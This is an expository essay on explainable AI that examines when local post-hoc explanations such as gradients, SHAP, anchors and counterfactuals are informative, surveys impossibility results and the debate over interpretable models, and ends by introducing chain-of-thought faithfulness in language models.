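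Finding a causal model from data is difficult. A hidden common cause can make one variable appear to cause another, the data needed can grow exponentially with the number of variables, and even unlimited observations often leave several causal structures possible. Karimi accepts that using causal models replaces one hard problem with another, and that correlations may be enough for someone who only wants to detect patterns or anomalies. He also reports the objection that people explain events in terms of objects and forces, which do not fit easily into a list of variables and equations. But this objection concerns how to express an explanation, and a causal claim can be correct even if its recipient would have put it differently.

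Questions about f itself are easier to answer than questions about the world. Much of the causal model for f is already available, since anyone with the program can change an input or an intermediate value and run it. Questions about the world need evidence that f does not contain. For example, running f with a lower debt shows whether the bank would approve a refused applicant, but not whether paying off the debt would make her less likely to default on the new loan.

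## How much an explanation reveals about the model

A refused loan applicant asks why the model refused her, and the explainer returns that her score was negative. This explainer, E(f, x) = f(x), repeats the prediction. Its output depends on the model and her application, is true, and is "valid" in Wolf and colleagues' sense, since anyone can recover the prediction from it. But she learns nothing from it because she already knew the prediction.

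An explanation can therefore be correct and still useless. Günther and colleagues add the requirement that an explanation tell us something substantial about f that the prediction did not. The results below come from the September 2025 version of their paper, which now has the title *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*

### Ruling out functions

Before we receive an explanation, we know at least that f belongs to some class F of functions. If a bank reveals only that it uses a decision tree with at most three levels of questions, F is the set of all such trees. Learning the prediction at x0 narrows the class to

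F_predict = { g in F : g(x0) = f(x0) },

and the explanation narrows it further to

F_explain = { g in F : g(x0) = f(x0) and E(g, x0) = E(f, x0) }.

If the method allows several answers, as counterfactual methods do, F_explain contains every function in F_predict for which the given answer is also allowed.

An explanation is trivial if it rules out no models beyond those the prediction already rules out. Repeating the prediction is trivial, and so is any explanation that doesn't depend on f, such as pointing out the largest number on the application form. In the running example f(x1, x2) = 2·x1 + x1·x2^4, the gradient (3, 4) at (1, 1) is not trivial, because it rules out the function 3·x1, which gives the same prediction at that point.

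Ruling out a few functions may not help much, though. A decision tree's output is constant within each of its boxes, so its gradient is zero everywhere except on the boundaries. A gradient of zero at x0 excludes only the trees with a boundary at x0. Günther and colleagues therefore call an explanation informative only if F_explain is less complex than F_predict, and they measure complexity by how well a set of functions can fit pure noise.

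To compute this measure, called Rademacher complexity, we draw n inputs at random and toss a coin for each one to give it the label +1 or −1. We then pick the function in the set that best matches these labels and record how well it does. The complexity is the average result over many repetitions:

R_n(F) = E[ max over g in F of (1/n) · Σ σ_i · g(x_i) ],

where σ_i is the random label of input x_i. If all outputs lie between −1 and 1, a set that can match any labels has a complexity of 1. A set containing a single function has a complexity of 0, because its matches and mismatches cancel out on average.

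For example, suppose we know that f is a straight line on the interval from 0 to 1, with a slope between −1 and 1, and that f(0.5) = 0. The remaining functions are w·(x − 0.5) for every slope w in that range. With one random input x, the best match to the coin has slope 1 or −1 and achieves |x − 0.5|, which averages 0.25. Once the gradient reveals w, only one function remains and the complexity falls from 0.25 to 0, so the gradient is informative.

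### What a gradient settles

The same is true of any affine function, meaning a constant plus a weighted sum of the features, since the prediction and the gradient together determine it completely. But a small departure from a straight line is enough to change this. Compare

f(x) = x and g(x) = x + 0.001·sin(5000·(x − x0)).

The two functions agree at x0 and never differ by more than 0.001, so a bank could use either one and get almost the same results. But their slopes at x0 are 1 and 6, and about 0.0006 away from x0, the slope of g is −4. If x is income in hundreds of thousands of pounds, two applicants whose incomes differ by about £63 would receive opposite explanations under g.

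Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are uninformative even if we know that f stays within a tiny distance ε of a straight line. Gradients are also uninformative if we know only that f is differentiable with outputs between −1 and 1, or that it is a polynomial with outputs in that range.

The proof starts with n random inputs with random labels, and the function g in F_predict that matches the labels best. With probability one, none of the inputs is exactly x0, so some small neighborhood of x0 contains none of them. We can bend g inside this neighborhood until its gradient at x0 equals that of f, without changing its prediction at x0 or its values outside the neighborhood. The new function has the right prediction and the right gradient, so it belongs to F_explain, and it matches the labels as well as g did. F_explain can therefore fit noise just as well as F_predict.

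To make gradients informative, we need to know something about f that prevents this bending. A limit on the slope is not enough, because a function can still switch between two moderate slopes very quickly. Günther and colleagues also limit how fast the gradient changes:

‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ β·‖x − y‖ for all x and y.

Under this condition, the gradient at x0 predicts the output at a distance r with an error of at most β·r²/2. With β = 1, the error 0.1 away from x0 is at most 0.005. The function g above has β = 25,000, so the bound at the same distance is 125, which is useless. Gradients still count as informative for every finite β, because the definition only requires the complexity to fall by some amount, however small. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet measure how much information an explanation contains.

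Limiting a polynomial's degree and coefficients has the same effect. The gradient (3, 4) is informative to someone who knows that the running example is a polynomial of degree at most 5 with coefficients no larger than 2.

Another option is to add information to the explanation itself. A locally stable explanation consists of the usual explanation, a radius r and a number δ. The provider guarantees that the usual explanation changes by at most δ per unit of distance between any two inputs within r of x0. With this guarantee, gradients are informative over all differentiable functions with a limited slope. An honest provider of g would have to state either a very small radius or a δ of 25,000, and either would give the recipient a reason not to rely on the slope of 6.

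### SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals

A gradient depends only on the immediate surroundings of x0, so it reveals little about the rest of f. SHAP averages outputs over large parts of the input space, but with d features, its scores give only d equations about 2^d − 1 unknown averages. For 20 features, that is 20 equations with 1,048,575 unknowns.

Günther and colleagues show that the marginal version of SHAP is uninformative over decision trees of unlimited depth. The scores at x0 depend only on the overall average output and on f at inputs that share at least one feature value with x0. If the features are continuous, a random input almost never shares a value with x0. A sufficiently deep tree can therefore put each of the n random inputs in its own tiny box with its coin-flip label, and use the rest of the space to produce the required scores.

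This holds even for sums of one-feature functions, which are the best case for SHAP. The score for an income of £30,000 is then exactly that income's contribution minus the average contribution of income. But if the income function can be an arbitrarily deep tree, we can't infer anything from the score about the contribution of £30,001.

Limiting the depth helps because a tree of depth K has at most 2^K boxes. If the tree needs all of them to fit the random labels, it cannot also adjust its average output. The SHAP scores fix this average through the sum rule, so they rule out some of the fits, which makes SHAP informative. However, the proof requires at least 2^K random inputs, which is more than a million for a tree of depth 20.

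An anchor is an explanation in the form of a rule that the input x0 satisfies, such as "income above £40,000 and debt below £5,000". The rule describes a box in the input space. Its coverage is the probability that a random input falls inside the box, and its precision is the share of inputs in the box that receive the same label as x0. An anchor with precision 1 and positive coverage is informative over trees of any depth, because no function in F_explain can assign a different label inside the box. With lower precision, the anchor is uninformative over deep trees, because a deep tree can have its few exceptions exactly where the random inputs fall.

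An arbitrary counterfactual and the nearest one differ in the same way, because only the nearest one guarantees that every input closer to x0 has the same label as x0.

| Explanation | Uninformative over | Informative over |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | all differentiable functions | affine functions; functions with limited slope and curvature |
| Marginal SHAP | trees of any depth | trees of limited depth, for large n |
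| Anchor, precision between 0 and 1 | trees of any depth | trees of limited depth, for large n |
| Anchor, precision 1 | | trees of any depth |
| Any counterfactual | trees of any depth; all continuous functions | trees of limited depth, for large n; functions with limited slope, if the explanation includes the output |
| Nearest counterfactual | | trees of any depth; all continuous functions |

If the slope of f is limited, an ordinary counterfactual also reveals the model's decision for a region of inputs around it. Suppose a positive score means approval, the altered application scores 0.5, and f changes by at most 0.1 for every £1,000 of income. Then the bank also approves every application that differs from the altered one only in income, and by less than £5,000.

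The table does not quite support the paper's original title, *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, because two kinds of explanation are informative over very large classes of functions. The definition also concerns what the recipient knows about f rather than f itself. For example, f(x) = x is a very simple function, but its gradient is uninformative to someone who knows only that f is differentiable.

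An "uninformative" explanation can still be useful. Suppose an anchor covers a tenth of all applicants and has a precision of 99%. For a fixed f, a random applicant who satisfies the rule has a 99% chance of the stated outcome, which is worth knowing. Rademacher complexity does not reflect this because the function is chosen after the inputs are drawn, whereas a bank has to fix its model before the next applicants arrive. When the function is chosen afterwards, the 1% of exceptions can always fall on the inputs in the sample.

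Similarly, even when SHAP counts as uninformative, it reveals the model's average output exactly. Günther and colleagues' theorems show that current local explanations guarantee very little about any other particular case. But their conclusion that, without further assurances, "one cannot deduce any tangible information" from these explanations is too strong.

### Article 86 and the duty to explain

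Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people affected by certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems a right to a clear and meaningful explanation. Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that local post-hoc explanations in their current form could satisfy this. They think the recipient should ideally have some way to verify or contest an explanation. They argue that if the developer does not vouch for the simplicity of f or the local stability of the explanation, the recipient has too little information to do either. Rewording the explanation does not add the missing information.

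One could object that the applicant has a right to an explanation of her own decision, not to a general account of f. Günther and colleagues reply that explainers also examine f at other inputs, and that we cannot judge an explanation's quality in isolation. This seems right if she wants to contest the decision, because she needs to know what f returns for similar applicants to argue that the bank treated her inconsistently. But the theorems don't settle what the law requires. A court might accept a true statement of the main reasons for a refusal even if it is compatible with many functions, and Günther and colleagues acknowledge that how to interpret such laws is still disputed.

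In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) had already argued on legal, philosophical and technical grounds against relying on these methods when the provider may have reasons to mislead the recipient. The newer results also apply to honest providers, and even to a developer debugging her own model.

In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) propose that each explanation come with a card that describes its robustness and validity and gives instructions for interpreting it. They develop the proposal for counterfactuals and SHAP. The provider would be responsible for stating what the recipient can and cannot conclude from the explanation, and they suggest that this could put some provisions of the AI Act into practice.

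Someone still has to verify the claims on the card. If testing an anchor on 1,000 random inputs turns up no exception, we can be 95% confident that exceptions make up less than about 0.3% of the box, but we cannot conclude that the precision is 1. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan et al., 2026) proves that even highly simplified versions of explanations with provable guarantees are NP-hard to compute for a single input, meaning that no known algorithm finds them quickly in every case. But it gives efficient algorithms for global explanations of several types of model, including neural networks.

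Checking the provider's claims from outside is also difficult. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) proves upper and lower bounds on the number of queries that auditors or groups of users need when they pool a model's decisions and explanations and check them for consistency. A single applicant usually has one decision and one explanation, so she can't do this alone.

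### When relevance scores do no better than guessing

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues take up a narrower question than Günther and colleagues. They ask whether relevance scores are enough to answer one specific question about f near x, such as whether raising an applicant's income would raise or lower her score.

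They set this up as a hypothesis test. The first hypothesis is that f belongs to a set F0 of models, such as those whose output rises with income near x. The second is that f belongs to a set F1, such as those whose output falls. The user sees only the relevance scores and has to choose between the two hypotheses, though she may choose at random. Her specificity is the lowest probability, across all models in F0, that she correctly chooses F0. Her sensitivity is the corresponding probability for F1.

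Someone who ignores the scores and always chooses F1 with probability τ has a specificity of 1 − τ and a sensitivity of τ, which add up to 1. The theorem states that for every method that satisfies the sum rule and linearity, including SHAP and integrated gradients, and for every way of using its scores,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

The first condition is that the baseline includes values of the feature outside the neighbourhood in question, as a black image or the whole training set does. The second is that the class F is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near x with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet this second condition.

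The proof relies on changing f far away from x. If a model depends on only one feature, the sum rule and linearity fix that feature's score as f(x) minus the baseline output. Take x = 1 and a baseline of 0, so that the score is f(1) − f(0), and consider four models that connect f(0) to their values near 1 by a straight line:

| Behaviour between 0.9 and 1.1 | f(1) | f(0) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
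| rising, f(x) = x | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| falling, f(x) = 2 − x | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| rising, f(x) = x | 1 | 11 | −10 |
| falling, f(x) = 2 − x | 1 | −9 | 10 |

The first two models have the same score and the same prediction, but they respond to an increase in x in opposite ways. A user who sees a score of 0 cannot tell them apart, so whatever improves her chance of being right about one makes her equally more likely to be wrong about the other. In the last two models, the score and the slope have opposite signs. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any behaviour near x and any score, a sufficiently rich class contains a model with both.

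A positive score therefore does not imply that increasing the feature will increase the output, and a score of 0 does not imply that the feature has no effect. People do make such inferences. For example, a 2021 study of cancer trials, quoted by Bilodeau and colleagues, took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the measured risk to patients.

For small enough changes to the input, the gradient answers the question correctly. How small depends on the model, because a function can be flat at x and have a sharp bump just beyond it. Bilodeau and colleagues' formal statement of this result sets the distance before the model is chosen, which works only if the class of models limits how quickly slopes can change. Günther and colleagues need the same restriction to make gradients informative.

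### From the worst case to trained networks

The theorem concerns the worst model in a class, so it doesn't show how often scores are misleading in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues first show that errors can be common even in a very simple class. Take f(x) = a·x² − x at x = 1, with a baseline whose values average 0 and whose squares average 0.6. The slope is 2a − 1 and the score is 0.4a − 1. If a = 1, the slope is 1 but the score is −0.6. The score has the wrong sign whenever a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which is true of about 30% of models if a follows a standard normal distribution.

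They then tested trained networks on five tabular datasets, covering topics such as credit approval and the age of abalones, and three datasets of small images. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and explained 20 test inputs. They checked whether the scores could predict if raising a feature gave a higher average output than lowering it, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. To find the true answers, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the output.

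SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all of these tests. The plain gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over slightly altered inputs) did much better than guessing on some tabular tasks, but no method did on images. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks for tabular data were simple enough for local slopes to be a good guide.

These results are consistent with SHAP having computed its scores correctly, since both questions are about small changes near x rather than the difference from a baseline. The image tests also involve single pixels, which people rarely want to know about. But the tests do match a common use of the scores, and they show that this use can fail with ordinary trained networks as well as specially constructed ones.

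When the question is this specific, calling f directly can answer it. Suppose we want to know whether f responds to one feature within an interval of length δ next to x. Suppose also that f changes by at most L per unit of the feature, and that somewhere in the interval its output differs from f(x) by at least ε. The output must then also differ from f(x) over a stretch of at least ε/L around that point. A random query in the interval detects a difference with probability at least ε/(L·δ), so the probability that n queries all miss it is at most

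(1 − ε/(L·δ))^n.

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, 11 queries detect the dependence more than 91% of the time and never give a false positive. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a theorem of the same form, and show that their impossibility result for the relevance scores still holds under the limit L.

The number of direct queries needed rises exponentially with the number of features that may change together. For ten features, the paper estimates about 20,000 queries for a sensitivity above 90%. That many queries is not unusual for an explainer. In the paper's tabular experiments, SHAP averaged over 100 background inputs and 500 sets of features, which can mean 50,000 calls to the model for one explanation.

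### Rankings that change with retraining

*The Attribution Impossibility*, a May 2026 preprint by Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, claims another impossibility. It argues that if features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be at once faithful to the model, stable under retraining and complete. "Complete" here means that the method ranks every pair of features without ties, not that it satisfies the sum rule.

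Suppose income and debt-to-income ratio are nearly interchangeable, so that a model trained with one random seed relies more on income and a model trained with another relies more on the ratio. A stable ranking puts the features in the same order for both models. If it also has to put one feature first, it is wrong about one of the two models. This conclusion follows from the assumption that both kinds of model occur, so a reader can check it without software.

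Caraker and colleagues also verified their proofs in Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments. They report 305 theorems, and the more detailed results rely on 16 axioms. Lean can confirm that the theorems follow from the axioms, but not that the axioms describe how real models train. The team also surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them. They did both the Lean check and the survey themselves, so neither is independent confirmation. They also misdescribe Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as a proof that the sum rule and linearity cannot coexist. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both, which is why the theorem applies to them.

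The result has little bearing on E(f, x), where f is fixed, because an explainer that receives two different models can correctly return two different rankings. The result matters more for a bank that retrains its model every month and each time tells applicants which feature is most important. Caraker and colleagues suggest averaging the scores over at least 25 models and reporting ties, but the averaged scores describe a group of models rather than the one that made the decision.

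### Are real models this unrestricted?

Any trained model is more constrained than the model classes in Günther and colleagues' negative results. A neural network with fixed parameters usually has a limited slope over any bounded set of inputs, and a decision tree has a finite depth. But these limits may be too loose to help. A sum of 500 trees of depth 6 is equivalent to a single tree whose depth can reach 3,000, and the proof that SHAP is informative would then need at least 2^3000 random inputs.

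Training may restrict the functions a network can end up computing much more tightly than its architecture does. A network that could represent g(x) = x + 0.001·sin(5000·(x − x0)) is unlikely to learn it from data that fit a straight line. Günther and colleagues' framework can include g in F or exclude it, but has no way to represent g as improbable. For the same reason, if F contains every differentiable function, a thousand matching gradients provide no evidence within the framework that f is smooth, although most engineers would reasonably take them as such.

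The evidence on real networks is mixed. Günther and colleagues cite work showing that the gradients of ordinary image classifiers are often noisy and hard to interpret, while those of classifiers trained to resist small disturbances are often meaningful to people. Others have built accurate image classifiers with low curvature, so a model can meet the conditions under which gradients are informative and still be accurate. Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments suggest that gradients can be a good guide for small networks on tabular data, but that SHAP typically does poorly on questions about small changes in trained networks, not only in the worst case.

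A model's developer can investigate how smooth it is near a particular input by computing explanations at neighbouring inputs, or can choose a training method that limits curvature. The applicant usually can't do either. Unless the bank tells her what it found, her class F contains functions like g, even if the bank's model is as smooth as a straight line.

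## Whether the explainer must be separate from the model

The form E(f, x) keeps the explainer apart from the model. Developers train f for accuracy, and E then tries to make sense of it. Rudin objects to this arrangement for serious decisions, such as those about bail, medical treatment or credit. Her case has five steps:

1. An explanation of a black box f is a separate model g that should reproduce most of f's behaviour.
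2. If g agrees with f on every input and people can understand g, nobody needs f.
3. If g disagrees with f on some inputs, the explanation is wrong there.
4. Users don't know where the disagreements are, so they can't trust g, and therefore can't trust f either.
5. For most high-stakes problems, some model is both accurate and understandable.

She concludes that developers should find that model and use it instead of f.

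The definition in the opening step fits surrogates, such as a small decision tree that imitates f, but not everything an explainer can return. The gradient of the running example f(x1, x2) = 2·x1 + x1·x2^4 at (1, 1) is (3, 4), which is exactly true of f but isn't meant to reproduce it. Rudin's claim that "Explanations must be wrong" therefore applies only to explanations that stand in for the model.

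She objects that heatmaps leave too much out. In her example, the heatmap for why an image might show a Siberian husky looks essentially the same as the one for why it might show a transverse flute. Both may correctly mark the pixels the network is using, but neither shows how it uses them.

A surrogate can also mislead when it predicts well. ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS's scores for the risk of reoffending, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history.

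### If the copy is perfect

Two models can compute the same function even though one is much easier to read. Suppose f takes 20 yes-or-no answers, and a company stores it as a table with one row for each of the 1,048,576 possible inputs. An explainer returns the rule that f gives "yes" exactly when at least 11 answers are "yes". This rule matches f on every input and is easy to understand.

Rudin is right that the company could now delete the table, but it needed the explainer to find that out. The explanation also remains useful after the table is deleted, because people whom f refused last year may still want to know why. So a perfect explanation can be needed even if it makes f unnecessary for future decisions.

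### If the copy is imperfect

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, formalizes the claim that a simpler copy must be wrong somewhere. He measures the complexity of a function by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Any g with a lower complexity than f must differ from f on at least one input, because if they were equal everywhere, the shortest program for one would also compute the other, and they would have the same complexity.

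Most functions have no short description. With 20 yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output, there are 2^1,048,576 possible functions, but fewer than 2^10,001 programs of at most 10,000 bits. Trained models are not random functions, though, and the length of a model's file is a poor guide to its Kolmogorov complexity. The table of a million rows, for example, has a very short equivalent. No general procedure can compute this complexity, so we usually can't tell how short a perfect explanation of a given neural network could be.

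The theorem also does not specify how large the error is or where it occurs. In the running example, the linear function 3·x1 + 4·x2 − 4 approximates f poorly overall. At (2, 2) it returns 10, while f returns 36. But when both features lie between 0.9 and 1.1, its error is at most 0.12. An explanation that gives the linear function, the region and the error bound is simple and entirely true. Locally stable explanations, from *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025), include a similar guarantee for a region.

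Anyone who can call the model f can compare f(x) with the surrogate's output g(x) for a particular applicant, and discard the explanation if they differ. This weakens the claim that users can't know where an explanation fails. Rudin objects that if a surrogate agrees with f on 90% of inputs, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, but the comparison identifies the inputs where the two disagree. It doesn't show whether g used the same features as f, or what happens to similar applicants. An applicant who can't call f has to rely on the bank to make the comparison.

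Distrusting g doesn't justify distrusting f. A hospital can test a diagnostic model against later diagnoses without having an explanation of the model. A bad explanation removes only one possible reason to trust the model.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) approaches the same dilemma from the philosophy of science. It compares post-hoc explanations to scientific models, which often contain deliberate simplifications and still help people understand the world. This defence requires users to remain aware of where and how the explanation departs from the truth. It therefore supports the linear function with its error bound well, but is much weaker for the many LIME explanations that come without any statement of their error.

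The paper also points out that interpretable models are simplifications too. This is true, but they simplify the outcome being predicted, not the way the decision is made. If a bank decides by a three-line rule, the rule may describe only crudely who repays loans, but it describes exactly how the bank decides. A surrogate that approximates the bank's model can be wrong about who repays and also about how the bank decides.

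Critics are harsher about post-hoc explanations in medicine. According to *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025), they regard these explanations as rationalisations that satisfy doctors' curiosity without giving them any real understanding of the system.

### The proxy paradox

In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) restate Rudin's dilemma as a logical paradox. Let M1 be a black box and M2 the proxy model that explains it. If M2 represents M1 completely and faithfully, M1 was already interpretable and M2 is unnecessary. Otherwise, the relationship between the two models is opaque, and we need a third model, M3, to explain it. M3 in turn either explains everything, which makes the whole arrangement unnecessary, or needs an M4, and so on without end.

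They compare this to Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that do not contain themselves. The comparison is strained, since no model here has to refer to itself. They describe a regress, which begins only if every incomplete explanation needs another explanation. The linear function with its error bound is incomplete, but a reader who knows the bound doesn't need an M3 to use it. In their glossary, a proxy is "either unfaithful, or its faithfulness is unknown", which leaves out a proxy that is unfaithful to a known degree.

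Their practical advice doesn't depend on the paradox. They want experts to verify and certify what a system does. They compare this to how doctors have prescribed the painkiller acetaminophen for decades on the basis of clinical tests, although its mechanism is not fully understood. They also accept that explanation tools help developers find faults. Certification can show that a bank's model is accurate overall, but a refused applicant would still not know what to change.

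### When something has to give

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, accept that a short explanation of a complex model must be incomplete, but their conclusion is nearly the opposite of Rudin's. They prove that four things cannot all hold at once: a complex environment, a model that performs well, an explanation that people can interpret, and complete faithfulness. Interpretability is hard to define, so they require only that the explanation be short, which is a necessary condition for interpretability.

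Their result, leaving out small terms, is

length of the explanation + expected log-perplexity ≥ expected complexity of the right output, given the input.

The log-perplexity is the number of bits needed to encode the right output using the model's probabilities, so it is low for a good model. The complexity on the right is the length of the shortest program that turns the input into that output. A completely faithful explanation lets its reader compute the model's probabilities, which can be used to compress the right output into a code. The explanation and the code together describe the output, so their combined length can't be less than the complexity.

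For a single loan decision the bound is almost trivial, because "yes" or "no" takes only one bit. But suppose the right answers for a million decisions together have a complexity of 500,000 bits given the applications, and a good model reduces the code to 100,000 bits. A completely faithful explanation then needs about 400,000 bits, or roughly 8,000 words of plain text.

Suzuki and Wang would give up complete faithfulness, because they think most applications can't sacrifice performance or interpretability. Explanations should cover the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the application, and regulators should assume explanations are always incomplete. Rudin would instead give up the complex model. The inequality applies to her proposal as well, because an interpretable model is a short and completely faithful explanation of itself, so it must perform badly in a sufficiently complex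 environment. Whether her proposal works depends on how complex the problem is, which is an empirical question.

### The cost in accuracy

Rudin's best-known example is a rule list produced by CORELS, an algorithm that searches for short if-then rules. On data from Broward County, Florida, the list predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

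The short list also makes a form less likely to contain a typing error. If clerks mistype 1% of entries independently, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one error, compared with about 3% of forms with three.

CORELS finds such lists by minimising

share of training cases misclassified + λ · number of rules.

With λ = 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if the rule reduces error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best rule list is hard in general, but CORELS found it in under a minute on the Florida data.

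Rudin also cites a 2018 credit-scoring contest run by the company FICO, whose organisers asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Interpretable models did just as well as black boxes, and one won a prize. In her own work on failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped her team find errors in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did.

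She gives a general reason to expect such results. With limited data, many different models are nearly as accurate as the best one. She calls these models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a model that people can read. This argument supports replacing f rather than explaining it, since the readable model may decide individual cases differently. It also depends on the assumption that the set is large.

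The more recent *XNNTab* (2025) compares black boxes with interpretable models on seven tabular datasets. Its own model, also called XNNTab, is a neural network made readable with a sparse autoencoder. The scores are macro F1, the average across classes of a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms.

| Dataset | Best black box | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XNNTab |
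|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD | 0.815 | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.795 |
| CH | 0.751 | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.752 |
| CR | 0.716 | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.700 |
| SB | 0.957 | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.948 |
| CO | 0.942 | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.878 |
| GE | 0.638 | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.634 |
| CA | 0.974 | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.955 |

The best interpretable model beats the best black box by 0.001 on one dataset and loses by 0.004 to 0.064 on the other six, with an average loss of about 0.02. Without XNNTab the losses are larger, ranging from 0.015 to 0.19. The size of the loss therefore depends heavily on whether XNNTab is interpretable, and the team that built it made that classification. XNNTab is also harder to read than a rule list, because the names of its features need testing.

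The same doubt applies to additive models, which add up one curve for each feature and sometimes one surface for each pair of features. Researchers usually count them as interpretable because people can plot every component. But *BAM* (Koike, 2026) finds that the surfaces learned by popular methods are often so irregular that practitioners can't check them against what they know. Koike restricts each surface to a simple bell shape. On six benchmarks, these models were about as accurate as standard additive models without pairs, and approached the accuracy of models with irregular surfaces.

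Simple models can also take longer to train. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 tabular datasets, and the methods that explicitly search for sparse models took significantly longer.

These results all concern tables with meaningful columns. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models remain competitive with neural networks on such data, especially in small datasets, while deep networks generally do best in domains with plentiful data. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, hold that more interpretable models are generally less accurate, but add that simple models do well on simple problems, so the two sides disagree less than they appear to.

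For images, Rudin points to networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with learned examples, such as a typical head or throat. These networks were about as accurate as the black-box models they were built from. The comparisons determine the label, but the network's measure of similarity still comes from many layers that nobody can interpret.

Some tasks may have no accurate simple model. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* makes this objection, and reports an argument by Watson and colleagues that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best health outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. Rudin had not yet found a high-stakes application that needed a black box. One of her policy proposals is compatible with both positions, because it only requires organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same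 problem, so that anyone can see any accuracy gained by using the black box.

### Reading the model directly

A bank that uses a readable model doesn't need a surrogate, but its customers may still need an explanation. *No silver bullet* argues that even decision trees must be explained and that "interpretable model" has no rigorous definition.

A path through a decision tree can include conditions that aren't needed to explain the output. For example, a tree can compute "x1 or x2" by checking x1 first, returning 1 if x1 = 1, and otherwise checking x2 and returning its value. For the input (0, 1), the path gives the explanation "x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, so the output is 1". But x2 = 1 guarantees the output by itself, so the condition x1 = 0 is unnecessary. In a deep tree, a path may contain many such conditions. An explainer can remove them and, since the model is small, prove that the shorter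 explanation is correct.

Merry and colleagues offer a test for whether a model is inherently explainable. They first draw the model as a graph, with a node for each input, operation and output, and arrows for the flow of data. They then explain it from the bottom up:

1. Divide the graph into parts and state what each part does, with evidence. They call this a leaf annotation.
2. State how neighbouring parts combine, again with evidence. This is a composition annotation.
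3. Continue combining until one statement covers the whole model, from inputs to output.

The model passes if every node belongs to an explained part and every combination of parts has its own explanation. For example, if we know that one part computes a risk from age and another computes a risk from blood pressure, we still don't know whether the model adds the two risks or multiplies them.

Program B computes the running example as a sum of two terms, so one could explain each term and then the addition. Program A computes the same f in different steps and would need different annotations. The test therefore applies to the program, not to the function alone.

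Merry and colleagues tried the test on several kinds of model. A linear regression with five features passes easily, since each feature contributes its coefficient per unit and the contributions add up. With 10,000 features, each part is just as easy to explain, but being told that 10,000 numbers add up helps hardly anyone. Such a regression passes in a useful sense only if its features fall into meaningful groups. Decision trees usually pass, because each path is a rule and exactly one path applies to any input.

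Merry and colleagues' longest example is PREDICT, a model that about a third of primary care practices in New Zealand use to estimate the five-year risk of cardiovascular disease. It has 12 predictors and 3 interaction terms. They explain it with 12 leaf annotations, 4 that combine the predictors into clinical groups, and 1 for the whole model. According to one annotation, each extra year of age raises the risk by about 7 to 8%, so ten years roughly double it. But the model also multiplies age by diabetes status and by blood pressure, so the effect of a year varies between patients, and the annotations about combinations have to account for this.

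Merry and colleagues used generative AI to draft the explanation and checked it by hand against the original publications. This is allowed because the test is whether the claims are true, regardless of who wrote them. They do not report a study of whether doctors or patients understand the explanation, which is a separate question.

Their argument against dense neural networks is less convincing. A small network with 4 inputs, two layers of 16 neurons and 1 output has 336 connections, so it has about 10^101 possible sets of connections. They conclude that searching for meaningful parts is intractable. But the regression with 10,000 features has 2^10,000 sets of connections, far more than the network, and they divide it into parts without searching. A better argument is that a dense network has no obvious boundaries between parts, so researchers who look for circuits find the boundaries by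 experiment.

The test is also meant to be sufficient but not necessary, so failing to find a good set of annotations doesn't prove that none exists. However, Merry and colleagues later write as if dense networks had failed conclusively.

A model that passes can still be wrong about the world, as they acknowledge, but people can see the fault. Judges who use COMPAS may not know that it ignores how serious the current crime is. With the rule list, judges would notice at once that the current crime is missing and could take it into account themselves.

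### Models that write their own explanation

Large language models can explain themselves in words. Many of them write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, so the output has two parts:

f(x) = (r, y),

where r is the reasoning and y the answer. A language model generates text one token at a time, and each token can depend on all the earlier ones. The reasoning can therefore influence the answer. If the model gives its answer first and then justifies it, the justification comes too late to have influenced that answer.

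A user who reads r may want to know whether r mentions everything that drove the answer, and whether the answer depended on r at all. Either can be true without the other, so each needs its own experiment.

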